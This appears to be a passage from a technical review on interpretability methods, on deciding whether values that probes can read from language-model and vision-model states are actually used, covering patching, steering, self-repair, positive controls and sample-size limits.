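Erasure is harder to interpret in arithmetic because it predicts more mistakes but no specific counterfactual answer. If the state contains copies of the 12 and the 9, a probe can compute 21 by adding them, so making 21 unreadable means damaging the copies too. The model might then get the problem wrong because those inputs were damaged. If it still answers 17, it may have used a copy of 21 at another position, or not used 21 at all.

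## Deciding whether a null result means the value is unused

Suppose a researcher changes the 21 to 30 at the word "more" in the sticker problem, and the model still answers 17. The model may not use the 21 from that position. Or it may use the 21, but the edit was in the wrong place, changed too little, or was undone later in the run.

### How an edit can miss a value the model uses

An edit may have no effect because it is at the wrong token or layer. One can check this by replacing the whole state at each position, over a range of layers, and seeing where the answer changes. This test doesn't depend on finding the right directions, so where it has no effect, a narrower edit is unlikely to work.

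A second copy of the value can also keep the answer the same when a researcher changes the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes two forms. In overdetermination, two copies of the 21 both feed the answer, and either would be enough. In preemption, one copy is a backup that matters only when the other is missing. Preemption is easier to find, because a researcher can remove the known copy and see what starts to matter. Overdetermination may require a search over sets of positions, since changing either copy alone doesn't change the answer. For intermediate values, Shalev Merin recommends replacing the states at every position between the numbers and the answer at once.

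*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that other parts of a model can hide a component's effect almost completely. In one task, GPT-2 Small fills in "Mary" in a sentence about Mary and John. Inserting one attention head's normal output into a run on a prompt with different names raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.575, but replacing that output during a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.294. The second test alone would rank the head twelfth instead of first, so patching in both directions is worthwhile. Disabling the main group of name-copying heads also raised another head's effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

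Editing an intermediate value may have no effect if the answer has already formed. For example, if a state holds both the intermediate value 21 and the answer 17, changing the 21 leaves the 17 in place, and the model can still write it. To avoid this, the researcher can edit the value before the answer is readable, or reapply the edit throughout the layers where the answer forms.

The edit may also cover only some of the directions that represent the value. Later layers then receive a mixture of 21 and 30, which may not be enough to change the answer. Removing the directions for copied inputs makes partial coverage more likely, because those directions often overlap with the value's. A whole-state patch at the same place shows whether a complete replacement would work. It also helps to report how much of the value's subspace is left after the removal.

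Finally, the signal may be too weak to yield a useful direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed directions that predicted whether a model would give in and change its answer. A direction with a probe score of 0.632 was statistically significant, but removing it had no effect on behaviour. Removing one that scored 0.710 also had no effect, but removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. With only three models, these scores don't establish a general threshold.

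If the direction is good but the push along it is too small, a stronger push should produce an effect. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) tested this by repeating its edits at several strengths and comparing them with random pushes of the same size. Where it reports no effect, the response stayed flat at every strength. This is good evidence that the push was not too small, but the probe's direction could still differ from the one the model uses.

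### Self-repair

Later layers can also make up for an edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites their estimate that compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, which leaves about 30% for a test to detect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual attention heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token, without going through later components. They define

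self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalisation step, which divides the state by its size. Removing a head's output tends to make the state smaller, so the division amplifies what remains.

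"Repair" suggests that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that the compensating parts were already working against the signal. They varied the strength of a signal, λ, in models that judge whether statements are true. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is neutral, and at −1 it takes its value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component r is

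E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the main signal. For example, if the main signal contributes 2λ to the correct verdict and the counterweight contributes −0.5λ, the normal total is 1.5λ. Neutralising the signal also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the total falls by 1.5λ rather than 2λ. The 0.5λ difference can be mistaken for repair by another part of the model.

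Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at strengths between them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues think this is the single explanation for self-repair. That claim is broad given that most of the evidence comes from one task and from components chosen for their link to words about truth.

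Partial compensation matters more when researchers count hits than when they measure probabilities. Suppose an edit would raise the score of 26 by 3 points relative to 17, enough to change the answer, but compensation reduces the increase to 1 point. The model still answers 17, so the hit rate is zero even though the edit had an effect. Plotting the relative score against the strength of the edit would show the effect.

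### Positive controls

If an edit fails even in a positive control, where the value is known to be used, its failure elsewhere is not evidence that the value is unused. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned such a check before testing whether a decodable answer affects what a model writes. Its steering edit should have moved the model towards a different candidate, but it changed none of 400 answers. The paper therefore calls its steering test uninterpretable and draws no causal conclusion from it.

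The control also has to match the real test in distance from the answer and signal strength. In Shalev Merin's experiments, a value the model was about to write explained 11–15% of the variance left after removing copies of the inputs. A possible intermediate value in Ouro-1.4B explained less than 1%. An edit that works on the first might well fail on the second, even if the model uses both.

### How many pairs are enough

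Even a good test can miss a rare effect if there are few pairs. If an edit really works in a share p of cases, the chance that it fails in all n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Pairs tested, with no hits | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

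A quick approximation is 3/n, the rule of three. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule, but also says to consider how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. Both the rule and the concern about methods apply to edits. The 400 failures in the steering check put a tight limit on how often that edit works, but they don't show whether the model uses the value. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found no hits in 1,000 cases at each steering strength, and limits its conclusion to the edits tested.

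The formula assumes the pairs are independent. A thousand pairs built from 12 story templates provide less information than a thousand unrelated problems, so Shalev Merin calculates uncertainty by resampling whole families of problems rather than single pairs.

### Used, not used and unclear

Besides the bar for *used* (a gain of at least 10 percentage points over a random subspace, with a confidence interval above zero), Shalev Merin's rule has three other outcomes:

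- The value is *not used* if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points.
- Anything else is *unclear*.
- If the positive control fails, the test is unscorable and gets none of these labels.

These labels apply only to the position and layers tested. The thresholds are conventions, and a value that the model uses in 5% of cases would be labeled unclear however many pairs the researcher tested. The advantage of the rule is that failing to show use doesn't automatically count as evidence of disuse. If neither edit produces any hits, about 149 independent pairs are needed to bring the upper limit below 2%.

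### A country the model never names

The earlier test in which Qwen2.5-7B named the capital of a city's country without writing the country is a control for both answers. Shalev Merin showed the model three worked examples, then asked it about 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The model could place every one of these cities in the right country and match it with the right capital.

The whole-state patches came before any tests of narrower edits. The table shows their results at more layers, as the share of prompts where the model named the capital of the donor city's country.

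| Layer after which the state was replaced | City's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| 4–12 | 82–84% | 0–5% |
| 16 | 72% | 0–5% |
| 20 | 58% | 0–5% |
| 24 | 0% | 100% |

The column with the higher values changes between layers 20 and 24. By layer 24 the last token already encodes the capital, so patching that token there transfers the answer itself.

The country was easy to read at both tokens. A simple readout assigned each state to the country with the closest average state. At the prompt's last token, it was right 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onwards, compared with 4% for guessing.

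The narrower edit replaced a 24-dimensional subspace for the country after layers 8, 12 and 16. The subspace excluded directions that came from the city's name, since a name can be a clue to the country. At the city's token, the edit changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs, close to the 85% from replacing the whole state. Editing a random subspace or the name's own directions never had this effect, and using a city from the same country did not change the answer. The edit never worked at the prompt's last token, where the country was also readable but did not affect the answer.

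This is strong evidence that the method can find an unwritten value in an ordinary language model. The zero effect at the last token is weaker evidence, because replacing the whole state there also had no effect. It mainly shows that the edit didn't create an effect through dormant directions. The country was also an easy case, since excluding the name's directions left 99% of the country's subspace.

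### A value used eight tokens later

The small transformers that Shalev Merin trained from scratch provide a control for distance. Each problem has the form "x + z; … w =" or "x − z; … w =", where the dots stand for six filler tokens. All numbers run from 0 to 22, and results wrap around after 22. The model must find s = x ± z, look up s in a fixed scrambled table T, and add w.

For example, 5 + 9 gives s = 14. If the table turns 14 into 3 and w is 6, the answer is 3 + 6 = 9. If an edit changes s to 20 and the table turns 20 into 11, the answer should become 11 + 6 = 17. Because the table is scrambled, an edit that only adds a fixed amount to the answer would not pass.

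DAS, which learns a subspace where edits change the answer, had already located s at the semicolon, eight tokens before the answer. Swapping either input there instead of s changed the answer in at most 8% of pairs. Shalev Merin's edit then detected s at the semicolon in all five models, outperforming a random subspace by 60–98 points. It did not detect s in five control models that trained on the same tokens but never needed s.

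To test the edit on a faint signal, Shalev Merin added noise to the states used to estimate the directions, without changing the model's own run. Before this, s explained 32–47% of the remaining variance. The edit still worked in all five models when noise reduced this share to 0.5%, below the roughly 1% explained by the possible intermediate value in Ouro-1.4B. But because the noise affected only the measurement, a value that the model itself stores faintly could behave differently.

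Another version of this test produced a false null. It removed the directions for both inputs, x and z, which left only 26–44% of the subspace for s. The edit then met the criterion for use in only three of the five models, even without added noise. In a fourth model the result was "not used", although the same edit without the removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs. When Shalev Merin removed only the directions for z, 55–67% of the subspace remained and the edit worked in all five models, even with the signal at 0.5%. An edit that is too strict about avoiding copied inputs can therefore miss a value the model uses.

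### A sum in Ouro-1.4B that may not be used

Ouro-1.4B, the looped model, solved word problems of the form a + b − c with two-digit answers. Shalev Merin supplied the first digit of the correct answer and examined the model's state at that digit, just before the model wrote the second. In the sticker problem, where the answer is 17, this would be the state at the 1.

The variance-based operation swap found a small but specific signal there. On problems that needed a + b, the sum explained 0.6% of the remaining variance and the difference 0.4%. On problems that needed a − b, the sum explained 0.1% and the difference 0.8%. The ratio of I to N was 0.63, well above the threshold of 0.30. After accounting for carrying and borrowing, it was still 0.57, above the threshold of 0.25 for this design. The result is narrow, though, because this adjustment reduced the sum's lead on the addition problems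 to 0.1% of the variance.

To test whether the model uses the sum, Shalev Merin replaced the sum's last digit with the one from another problem with the same c. For example, changing the sticker problem's 21 to 23 should change the answer from 17 to 19, and so the next digit from 7 to 9. Ouro-1.4B runs its layers four times, and Shalev Merin made the edits at the ends of different loops.

| When the edit was made | Hits when editing the answer | Hits when editing a + b | Hits when editing a random subspace |
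|---|---|---|---|
| After loop 1 | 0.9% | Unscorable | Unscorable |
| After loop 2 | 33% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| After loop 3 | 90% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| After loops 1, 2 and 3 | 91% | About 4% | 0.3% |

Editing the answer is the positive control. This edit fails after loop 1 because the later loops undo it. It works after loop 3, but by then the answer has formed and could override an edited sum. Repeating the edit after each of the first three loops avoids both problems, and editing the sum this way still changes the digit in only about 4% of pairs.

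The first analysis labelled a + b "not used" in Ouro-1.4B because editing the directions for a − b worked slightly more often than editing those for a + b. That comparison is a poor test, because in the small transformers, which did use s, editing the subspace for the opposite operation changed the answer about as often as editing the subspace for s. Compared with a random subspace alone, the gain in Ouro-1.4B is 3.9 points, with an interval of 2.7 to 5.1, so the result is unclear. Shalev Merin made this second comparison after seeing the results.

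Even the 4% may overstate the role of the sum. When two problems share the same c, different sums usually come with different answers, so the edit could have carried over a trace of the answer. Repeating the edit on pairs with equal answers but different sums gave a result that met the bar for "not used".

The model could also use a sum from an earlier position. Shalev Merin looked at the end of the sentence that introduces b, where a running total might appear. The operation swap gave an unclear result there. Replacing the whole state at every token in the last part of the sentence changed the answer in only 0.1% of pairs, while replacing the token for b itself changed it in 91%. The model takes b from b's own token, so these edits can't show whether it also forms a total at the end of the sentence.

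### A carry direction that does not steer

A carry is the 1 that moves to the next column when a column of digits adds up to 10 or more. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* tested whether Olmo-3-7B-Instruct uses the carries that a probe can read from its states. The model wrote out its reasoning, unlike in the direct-answer tests. The study compared the model at an early stage of fine-tuning with the final model.

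At the last token of the prompt, the probe identified the carry entering a column 71% of the time in the early version and 74% in the final one. Always guessing the more common value would score 57%. The steering edit then moved a state along the probe's direction, u, to the average position for the opposite carry:

h′ = h + (μ − u·h)u

Here μ is that average position. The test used problems where flipping the carry should change only one digit of the answer. As a control, the study moved the states the same distance along three random directions perpendicular to the probe's direction.

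The carry direction did no better than the random ones. Compared with them, it changed the log-probability difference between the counterfactual and original answers by 0.004 in the early version and −0.002 in the final one. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore changed by less than half a percent. Both confidence intervals were narrow and included zero, so a small sample is not the main problem.

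The study still does not conclude that carries are unused. Each edit applied to one token after one layer, so it would miss a carry spread across several tokens or layers or stored in a nonlinear form. The signal was also weak in places. At one of the three steering positions, two-thirds of the way through the written reasoning, the probe scored only 57% in the early version and 61% in the final one. The study also had no positive control to show that this kind of edit could change a carry anywhere.

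Two larger interventions don't establish whether the model uses the value. A learned subspace covering about half of the state's dimensions produced the exact counterfactual answer in 1 of 64 pairs in the early version and 8 of 64 in the final one. Replacing the whole layer-27 state at the eight tokens before the calculation never produced that answer in another 64 pairs. With only 64 pairs, the true rate could still be 4.6%, which is too high to count as "not used" under Shalev Merin's rule.

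The written reasoning may also have contained a second copy of the carry. In a separate experiment, blocking the final model's attention to the statement where it applied a carry disrupted the corresponding digit little more than blocking a random statement did. Also blocking the preceding statement, where the model had worked out the carry, disrupted the digit clearly more than blocking two random statements. It disrupted other digits too, so the loss of the carry may not explain all of the damage. But if a model can recover a carry from its own text, editing one internal state could easily have no effect.

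## Values that were readable but did nothing

It is easier to show that a value has no effect when the task has an exact formula and the value can affect the answer through only one route. Darade and Thorat used a task like this. They trained transformers from scratch to find one digit of a number written in another base, then compared what probes could read with what the answer depended on.

### A quotient that does not affect the answer

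The model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, which counts from zero at the right. Its answer should be the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

answer = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For example, 500 in base 7 is 1313. If D is 1, the steps are 7¹ = 7, then 500/7 ≈ 71.4, which rounds down to 71, and 71 mod 7 = 1. The intermediate values are 7, 71.4 and 71.

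Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer models from different random seeds, using numbers N up to 999 and bases B from 2 to 30. Each test problem paired a number and a base that the model had never seen together. The models answered 99.83% of these problems correctly on average, so they had learned more than a list of answers, at least within this range of numbers.

The test prompts give N, B and D in that order, followed by the positions where the model writes its answer. Because D comes last, the state at its token can hold information about all three numbers. Linear probes could read B^D there with an R² of 1.00 after layer 0, the first layer, and the quotient N/B^D, before and after rounding, with an R² of 0.96 after layer 2. The answer was easiest to read at the output positions after the last layer, with an R² of 0.94. This order makes it look as if the model works through the formula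 step by step.

A linear regression on N, B and D predicted the same values with an R² of only 0.25 for B^D, 0.50 for the quotient and 0.33 for the answer. This baseline is weaker than the copy ceiling because it can't treat each value of B or D as a separate category.

A second baseline is more revealing. When Darade and Thorat probed the same networks before training, with random weights, the intermediate values were already quite readable, in some cases almost as readable as after training. They measured how much of the possible improvement training achieved:

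(R² trained − R² untrained) / (1 − R² untrained)

For example, a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap. Training closed 98% of the gap for B^D after layer 0 and 89% of the gap for the answer at the output. It never closed more than 33% of the gap for the quotient at D's token.

#### Blocking and replacing what the output receives

In these prompts, only the output positions come after D's token, so the quotient at that token can affect the answer only if an output position attends to the token. Darade and Thorat blocked this attention at different layers.

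| Layers where the output could not attend to D's token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The answer depends most on attention in layer 1, which receives the state of D's token after layer 0. The quotient is most readable two layers later, but it is already highly readable in the earlier states, so these results don't rule out that the model uses it. Blocking attention can also put a model into a state it never normally enters.

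The patching experiment is more conclusive. At every layer, Darade and Thorat replaced the attention keys and values that the output positions received from D's token with those from a donor problem, and left everything else unchanged. Each problem had three donors, each with one number changed and a different answer.

Suppose the donor for the example above has N = 520 instead of 500. Its rounded quotient is 74, and its answer is 74 mod 7 = 4. If the output uses the quotient from D's token, the patch should change the answer from 1 to 4.

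| Number that differed in the donor | Model kept its original answer | Model gave the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output gets the digit position from this token, but no information about N or B that affects the answer. The quotient depends on both N and B, so the output cannot be using the quotient from this token. The last row is also a positive control. Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases where D differed, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three models.

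#### The other routes to the answer

Darade and Thorat then looked for the attention routes that the models need. They worked backwards from the output positions, blocking one route at a time and keeping those that clearly reduced accuracy when blocked. With only the selected routes, 28% of the possible routes between positions, the models still solved 93.40% of the test problems. Of the 18 routes found in any model, 17 appeared in all three.

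In this reduced network, N, B and D reach the output mostly by separate routes. In 27 runs across the three models, with varying thresholds, the search found no stable link that combined them earlier. The routes it finds are enough for most problems, but other sets of routes might work too.

The training may have favoured combining the numbers at the output, which works in any order. The models trained on prompts with N, B and D in all six orders, and in four of these D comes before at least one of the other numbers, so D's token cannot contain the quotient. A model trained only on the order N, B, D might have learned to use the quotient.

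Darade and Thorat did not break down the computation at the output positions, and they acknowledge that it could still follow an arithmetic procedure. For example, the model might form the 71 there and take the remainder. They found that the quotient at D's token does not supply the answer, which is a narrower claim than that the model never computes a quotient.

### Correct sums behind wrong answers

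A model's states can also contain information about the right result when the model writes a wrong one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* examined three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 problems wrong, and all but one of these errors affected the first digit. The study therefore selected 800 problems on which right and wrong answers were about equally common.

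The probes used the state at the equals sign, just before the answer. In the last few layers, they predicted the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time and the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. A probe that could read only the model's own answer would get the correct digit about half the time. To score over 90% overall, the probe must have been right on at least about 80% of the problems the model got wrong. The results for another model, Phi-3, were similar.

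The study never edited the correct sum, so it doesn't show that the sum had no effect on the output. It suggests that the states hold partial, noisy information about the result, which a probe can use better than the model's own output layer can. The correct digit may also have been a close second among the model's candidates, in which case the sum did affect the output, but not enough for the model to produce that digit.

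In a separate test on written solutions to word problems, an error detector built from a probe correctly flagged 178 wrong steps. When asked to redo those steps, the model corrected at most 11.8% of them.

A mismatch between the states and the output layer can produce this kind of gap. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this early in training. They took a state from an early version of Pythia-1B after the words "The keys to the cabinet". That version's output layer favoured "is", but the finished model's output layer favoured "are" when applied to the same state. They also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output layer learned, and the output caught up with the probe sooner when that layer learned faster. Something similar might explain wrong sums in Gemma, but this is a guess, since its output layer has finished training.

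### Counting objects in an image

A value can also be most readable at one layer and have its largest effect at another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes in an image. Each small square of the image is a token, and an extra token, called CLS, provides the final prediction. After fine-tuning on images with one to ten shapes, the model counted perfectly on its test set.

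Huang and Chang swapped states between images that differed in their number of shapes. In one experiment, they swapped the state of a token from a shape that appeared in both images. Inserting its middle-layer state from the two-shape run into the one-shape run made the model answer 2, and the opposite swap made it answer 1, even though the token of a shared shape should have carried nothing that would change the count. Probes could read the count only weakly from such tokens at those layers.

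In the final layers, probes could read the count from the shapes' tokens with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those tokens' states no longer changed the answer. By the middle layers, probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but swapping its state changed the answer only in the final layers.

The model's design explains part of this. The prediction comes from CLS, so another token's state after the last attention layer can't affect it. In the middle layers, the original count can still reach CLS from other tokens after the swap, so the null result there doesn't show that what CLS already holds has no effect on the prediction. Huang and Chang give a similar explanation but call it preliminary.

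The effective swaps were also imprecise. When the donor image had three shapes and the recipient had one, moving the state of the shape they shared made the model answer 2, never 3. The state seems to carry some information related to the count, but not an exact number. The swaps covered 20 pairs of images.

### Stating a fact without computing from it

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* compares what a model can report about a scene with what it can calculate from it. In the main test, models that handle both images and text answered questions about 160 sequences of changes to a count, based on 80 scenes. One prompt asked for the starting count. Another described two changes and asked for the final count. A third did the same but supplied the correct starting count.

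| Model | Correct starting count | Of these, wrong final count | Of these, corrected by supplying the starting count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 104 | 64 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96 | 11 | 11 |

The two larger models solved every problem when they received the starting count and the changes as symbols, so they could apply the changes. Having the right value in the prompt was not enough either. On 47 problems about the relative positions of objects, Qwen3.5-9B got 37 right when the prompt gave the starting relation, 11 when the prompt left it out, and 9 when the prompt included it but labelled it irrelevant. For the 4B model, supplying the relation made no clear difference.

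These results may not involve an internal value that the model computed but didn't use. A model that can state a count when asked may never form it while working on the longer question. The study's probes don't resolve this. In a test on 32 sequences from 16 scenes, the best probes for the state after the first change were 68.75% accurate, the same as a baseline that used only the prompt's words, numbers and length. The results show a real gap between a model's answers to two prompts, rather than between probe and intervention results from the same run.

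### A probe can combine used and unused features

Even a single probe can depend on some parts of a state that affect the output and others that barely do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B on prompts that asked the model to judge whether statements were true or false, but told it to answer incorrectly. They divided the model's state into features, directions that a separate network had learned from many such states. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that the model's answer was most sensitive to.

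When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked highly for both the probe and sensitivity, 13–27% of the answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of this difference comes from the selection method, because the shared features had to score well on sensitivity. When they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller: removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

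### Why unused values arise

#### Random networks make many values readable

A feed-forward layer with random weights produces hundreds of nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and a linear probe can add them up in whatever proportions fit its target. Multiplication shows how this can work:

4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)²

If one unit happened to respond to the square of a + b and another to the square of a − b, a probe could read the product ab from the difference between them. Real units don't calculate exact squares, but with enough of them a probe can often approximate the product well.

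Experiments on untrained networks support this explanation. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used probes to read properties of 32,054 molecules from a trained network and an untrained copy. The probe scores for the two networks differed by no more than 0.036 on any property. For drug-likeness, they were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so it had learned something that the probes did not detect.

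Probes can't read every value from a model with random weights. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied looped transformers that follow a chain of links from one item to the next. In an untrained model, probes for the items along the chain stayed within 0.008 of chance, so it makes sense to run the untrained baseline separately for each value and architecture.

Random weights account for much of the readability of Darade and Thorat's quotient, but not all of it, since training closed up to a third of the remaining gap. A high score before training also doesn't mean that the trained model ignores the value, because the model could learn during training to use a value that was already readable.

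#### The same weights run at every position

A transformer applies the same weights at every token position. If training develops a calculation because it helps at one position, that calculation may also run at others, where the model has no use for the result. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing.

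They distinguish circuit sharing from pre-caching, in which a position learns to prepare information for later positions. A pre-cached value may not help predict the next token, but the model uses it later. Circuit sharing is therefore the more likely source of values the model never uses.

Rofin and colleagues tested small transformers on sequences of ten random tokens followed by ten copies of the most common one. During the random part, probes could read which token was most common so far, even though knowing this could not help the model predict the next token.

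The researchers used separate weights for the two parts of the sequence to prevent circuit sharing. They also stopped errors at later positions from affecting training at earlier positions, to prevent pre-caching. Each change made the leading token harder to read during the random part, and both together had the largest effect.

They also estimated these influences in a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that made no difference to the next legal moves, the 95% confidence interval was 2.9 to 9.9 for the influence of circuit sharing and 0.6 to 3.1 for that of pre-caching. The direct influence of predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero. The result comes from a single training run, but it supports the idea that shared weights can create representations where the next prediction doesn't need them.

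Darade and Thorat suggest that shared weights could explain why the quotient is readable at D's token. The calculation that combines N, B and D at the output may partly run at that token too. They did not test this. One test would be to train the model with separate weights for the output positions and see whether the quotient becomes harder to read at D's token.

#### Earlier work leaves traces

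An inert value may also be a leftover in the residual stream. Suppose layer 5 writes a value with strength s along a direction u of length one that was previously empty. After layer 20, the reading along that direction is

u·h₂₀ = s + (everything that layers 6 to 20 add along u)

The value remains readable unless later layers cancel or obscure it. This follows from how a transformer works, but it is harder to show that a particular inert value is left over from earlier layers. A researcher would need to find a position where editing the value after early layers changes the model's answer and editing it after later layers does not, even though a probe can still read it there.

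The vision model is not a clear example, although swapping its shape tokens stopped working in the later layers. The count became more readable in those layers, so something must have added to it or made it clearer. Background tokens also developed a readable count, which circuit sharing would explain more naturally, because the layers that write the count into CLS also run on all the other tokens. Huang and Chang did not test either explanation.

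Shalev Merin could read the country at the last token of the prompt, where it had no effect. It may be a leftover or another product of shared weights, but the patches don't show which.

#### Another route supplies the answer

A value can also have no effect because the model gets the same information elsewhere. The best evidence is the fifth hidden vector in Liang and Pan's small model. It held a usable intermediate value, but swapping it almost never changed the answer.

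In Darade and Thorat's models, the separate routes for N, B and D supply enough information for most problems, so the model can usually answer without a quotient from D's token. The quotient could still be a partial backup, but not a complete one, because accuracy fell when Darade and Thorat blocked routes that carry N's digits directly to the output. They did not test whether the model relies more on the quotient when those routes are blocked. One could test this by repeating the patch with the routes blocked, using a donor that differs only in N.

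## A disputed case worked through: are sub-answers formed before anything is written?

A model that writes out its working may be finding the answer step by step or explaining an answer it already has. Kudo and colleagues conclude that language models have no answer ready when they finish reading a problem. They think the models compute the answer, and the sub-answers (intermediate values) it depends on, as they write. Shalev Merin checked this claim with a copy ceiling, an operation swap and an edit that leaves out copied inputs, and then with a test that needs neither a probe nor a chosen set of directions.

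### The original evidence

The main problems are two-step chains of single-digit equations, A = k ± B, B = d₁ ± d₂, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?, where B is the sub-answer. After seeing three worked examples, the model writes

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6

and it gets nearly every problem right. It has everything it needs to compute B once it reaches the 3 in the question, so it could have the 5 ready before it writes anything.

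In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any position in the question was 50.5% accurate for B and 17.9% for A, well below the 90% at which Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed. Once the model was writing, the best probes reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A. Across the nine models the team tested, the best accuracy for B before writing ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. For A, the best accuracy was 17.8% in five models, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. So the probes could decode something about B from the question, but usually little or nothing about A.

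Another version of the task adds an equation that the model doesn't need, as in A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5. Before the model wrote anything, the best probes scored 47.7% for B and 43.7% for C. During the writing, the score for B rose to 100% and the score for C fell to 23.7%. Kudo and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't derive values it doesn't need. The probes' partial success on B before the writing also seems to have little to do with the model needing B, since they did almost as well on C.

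They also patched states from one problem (the donor) into another (the recipient) after the model had written its steps. In one example, the recipient was A = 2 + B, B = 1 + 3 (answer 6), and the donor was A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4 (answer 7). Inserting donor states into the written steps could change the final answer to the donor's, but inserting them into the question could not. Each written step depended mainly on the one before it.

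This is good evidence that the final answer comes from the written steps, but weaker evidence about what the model had computed while reading the question. The steps repeat the question's equations, so after a patch to the question the model can still get the original numbers, and B itself, from the steps.

Kudo and colleagues also had the model answer directly, which removes this second source. According to Shalev Merin's summary of that condition, Qwen2.5-7B got 77.8% of the problems right, and the best probes before the answer scored 69.1% for B and 40.8% for A, both below the 90% threshold. Kudo and colleagues conclude that when the model gets a problem wrong, its states probably don't represent the sub-answers.

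### A threshold that misses a number in the question

Shalev Merin repeated the probing in Qwen2.5-7B and got somewhat higher scores before the written steps, 64% for B and 32% for A. A further check tested whether the 90% threshold would detect something the model certainly had. At the last token of the prompt, the same kind of probe read d₂, the second number in B's equation, with 99.8% accuracy, but d₁, the other number, with only 59%. By the threshold, the model would have lost d₁ by the end of the question, yet a minimal-pair probe read it there with 100% accuracy. A score of 50% or 64% for B therefore can't show that the model hasn't computed it.

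In the direct-answer condition, Shalev Merin's version of the model got 69% of 12,000 random problems right. The probe for B was 63% accurate at the end of B's equation, at most 58% at the last token of the prompt, and 74% just before the answer digit. Always guessing the most common value would score about 20%. A reader could easily mistake these results for evidence that the model forms a sub-answer early.

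The claim about wrong answers is also hard to confirm. When Shalev Merin compared problems with the same operations, the probe did 4 percentage points worse on problems the model got wrong, with an interval from 9 points worse to 1 point better. There may be a small difference in the direction Kudo and colleagues expected, or none. Without matching by operation, the probe did better on problems the model got wrong (77%) than on those it got right (73%), but two-thirds of the wrong answers came from problems in which both operations were subtractions, and B is easiest to read in those.

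### Copies, mixtures and edits

The table gives the direct-answer results at three tokens. The last three columns show how often the model gave the donor's answer after Shalev Merin replaced part or all of the state.

| Token | Probe accuracy for B | Excess over the copy ceiling | B's directions, copies and answer left in | B's directions, copies and answer removed | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
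| End of B's equation | 63% | 0.38 | 28% | 1% | 86% |
| Last token of the prompt | 58% | 0.14 | Unscorable | Unscorable | 0% |
| Just before the answer | 74% | 0.27 | 35% | 3% | 85% |

The probe's target here was the remainder of d₁ ± d₂ after division by 5. Judging by the copy ceiling alone, the model has combined d₁ and d₂ at all three tokens. The edit that leaves the copies in also seems to show that the model uses the result.

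The operation swap does not support this reading. At all three tokens, the difference explained more of the variance than the sum did, on both addition and subtraction problems. A small part of the signal did follow the operation, so the result is inconclusive. In the positive controls, the same pattern appeared three tokens before the model wrote a value, so the pattern doesn't show that B is absent either.

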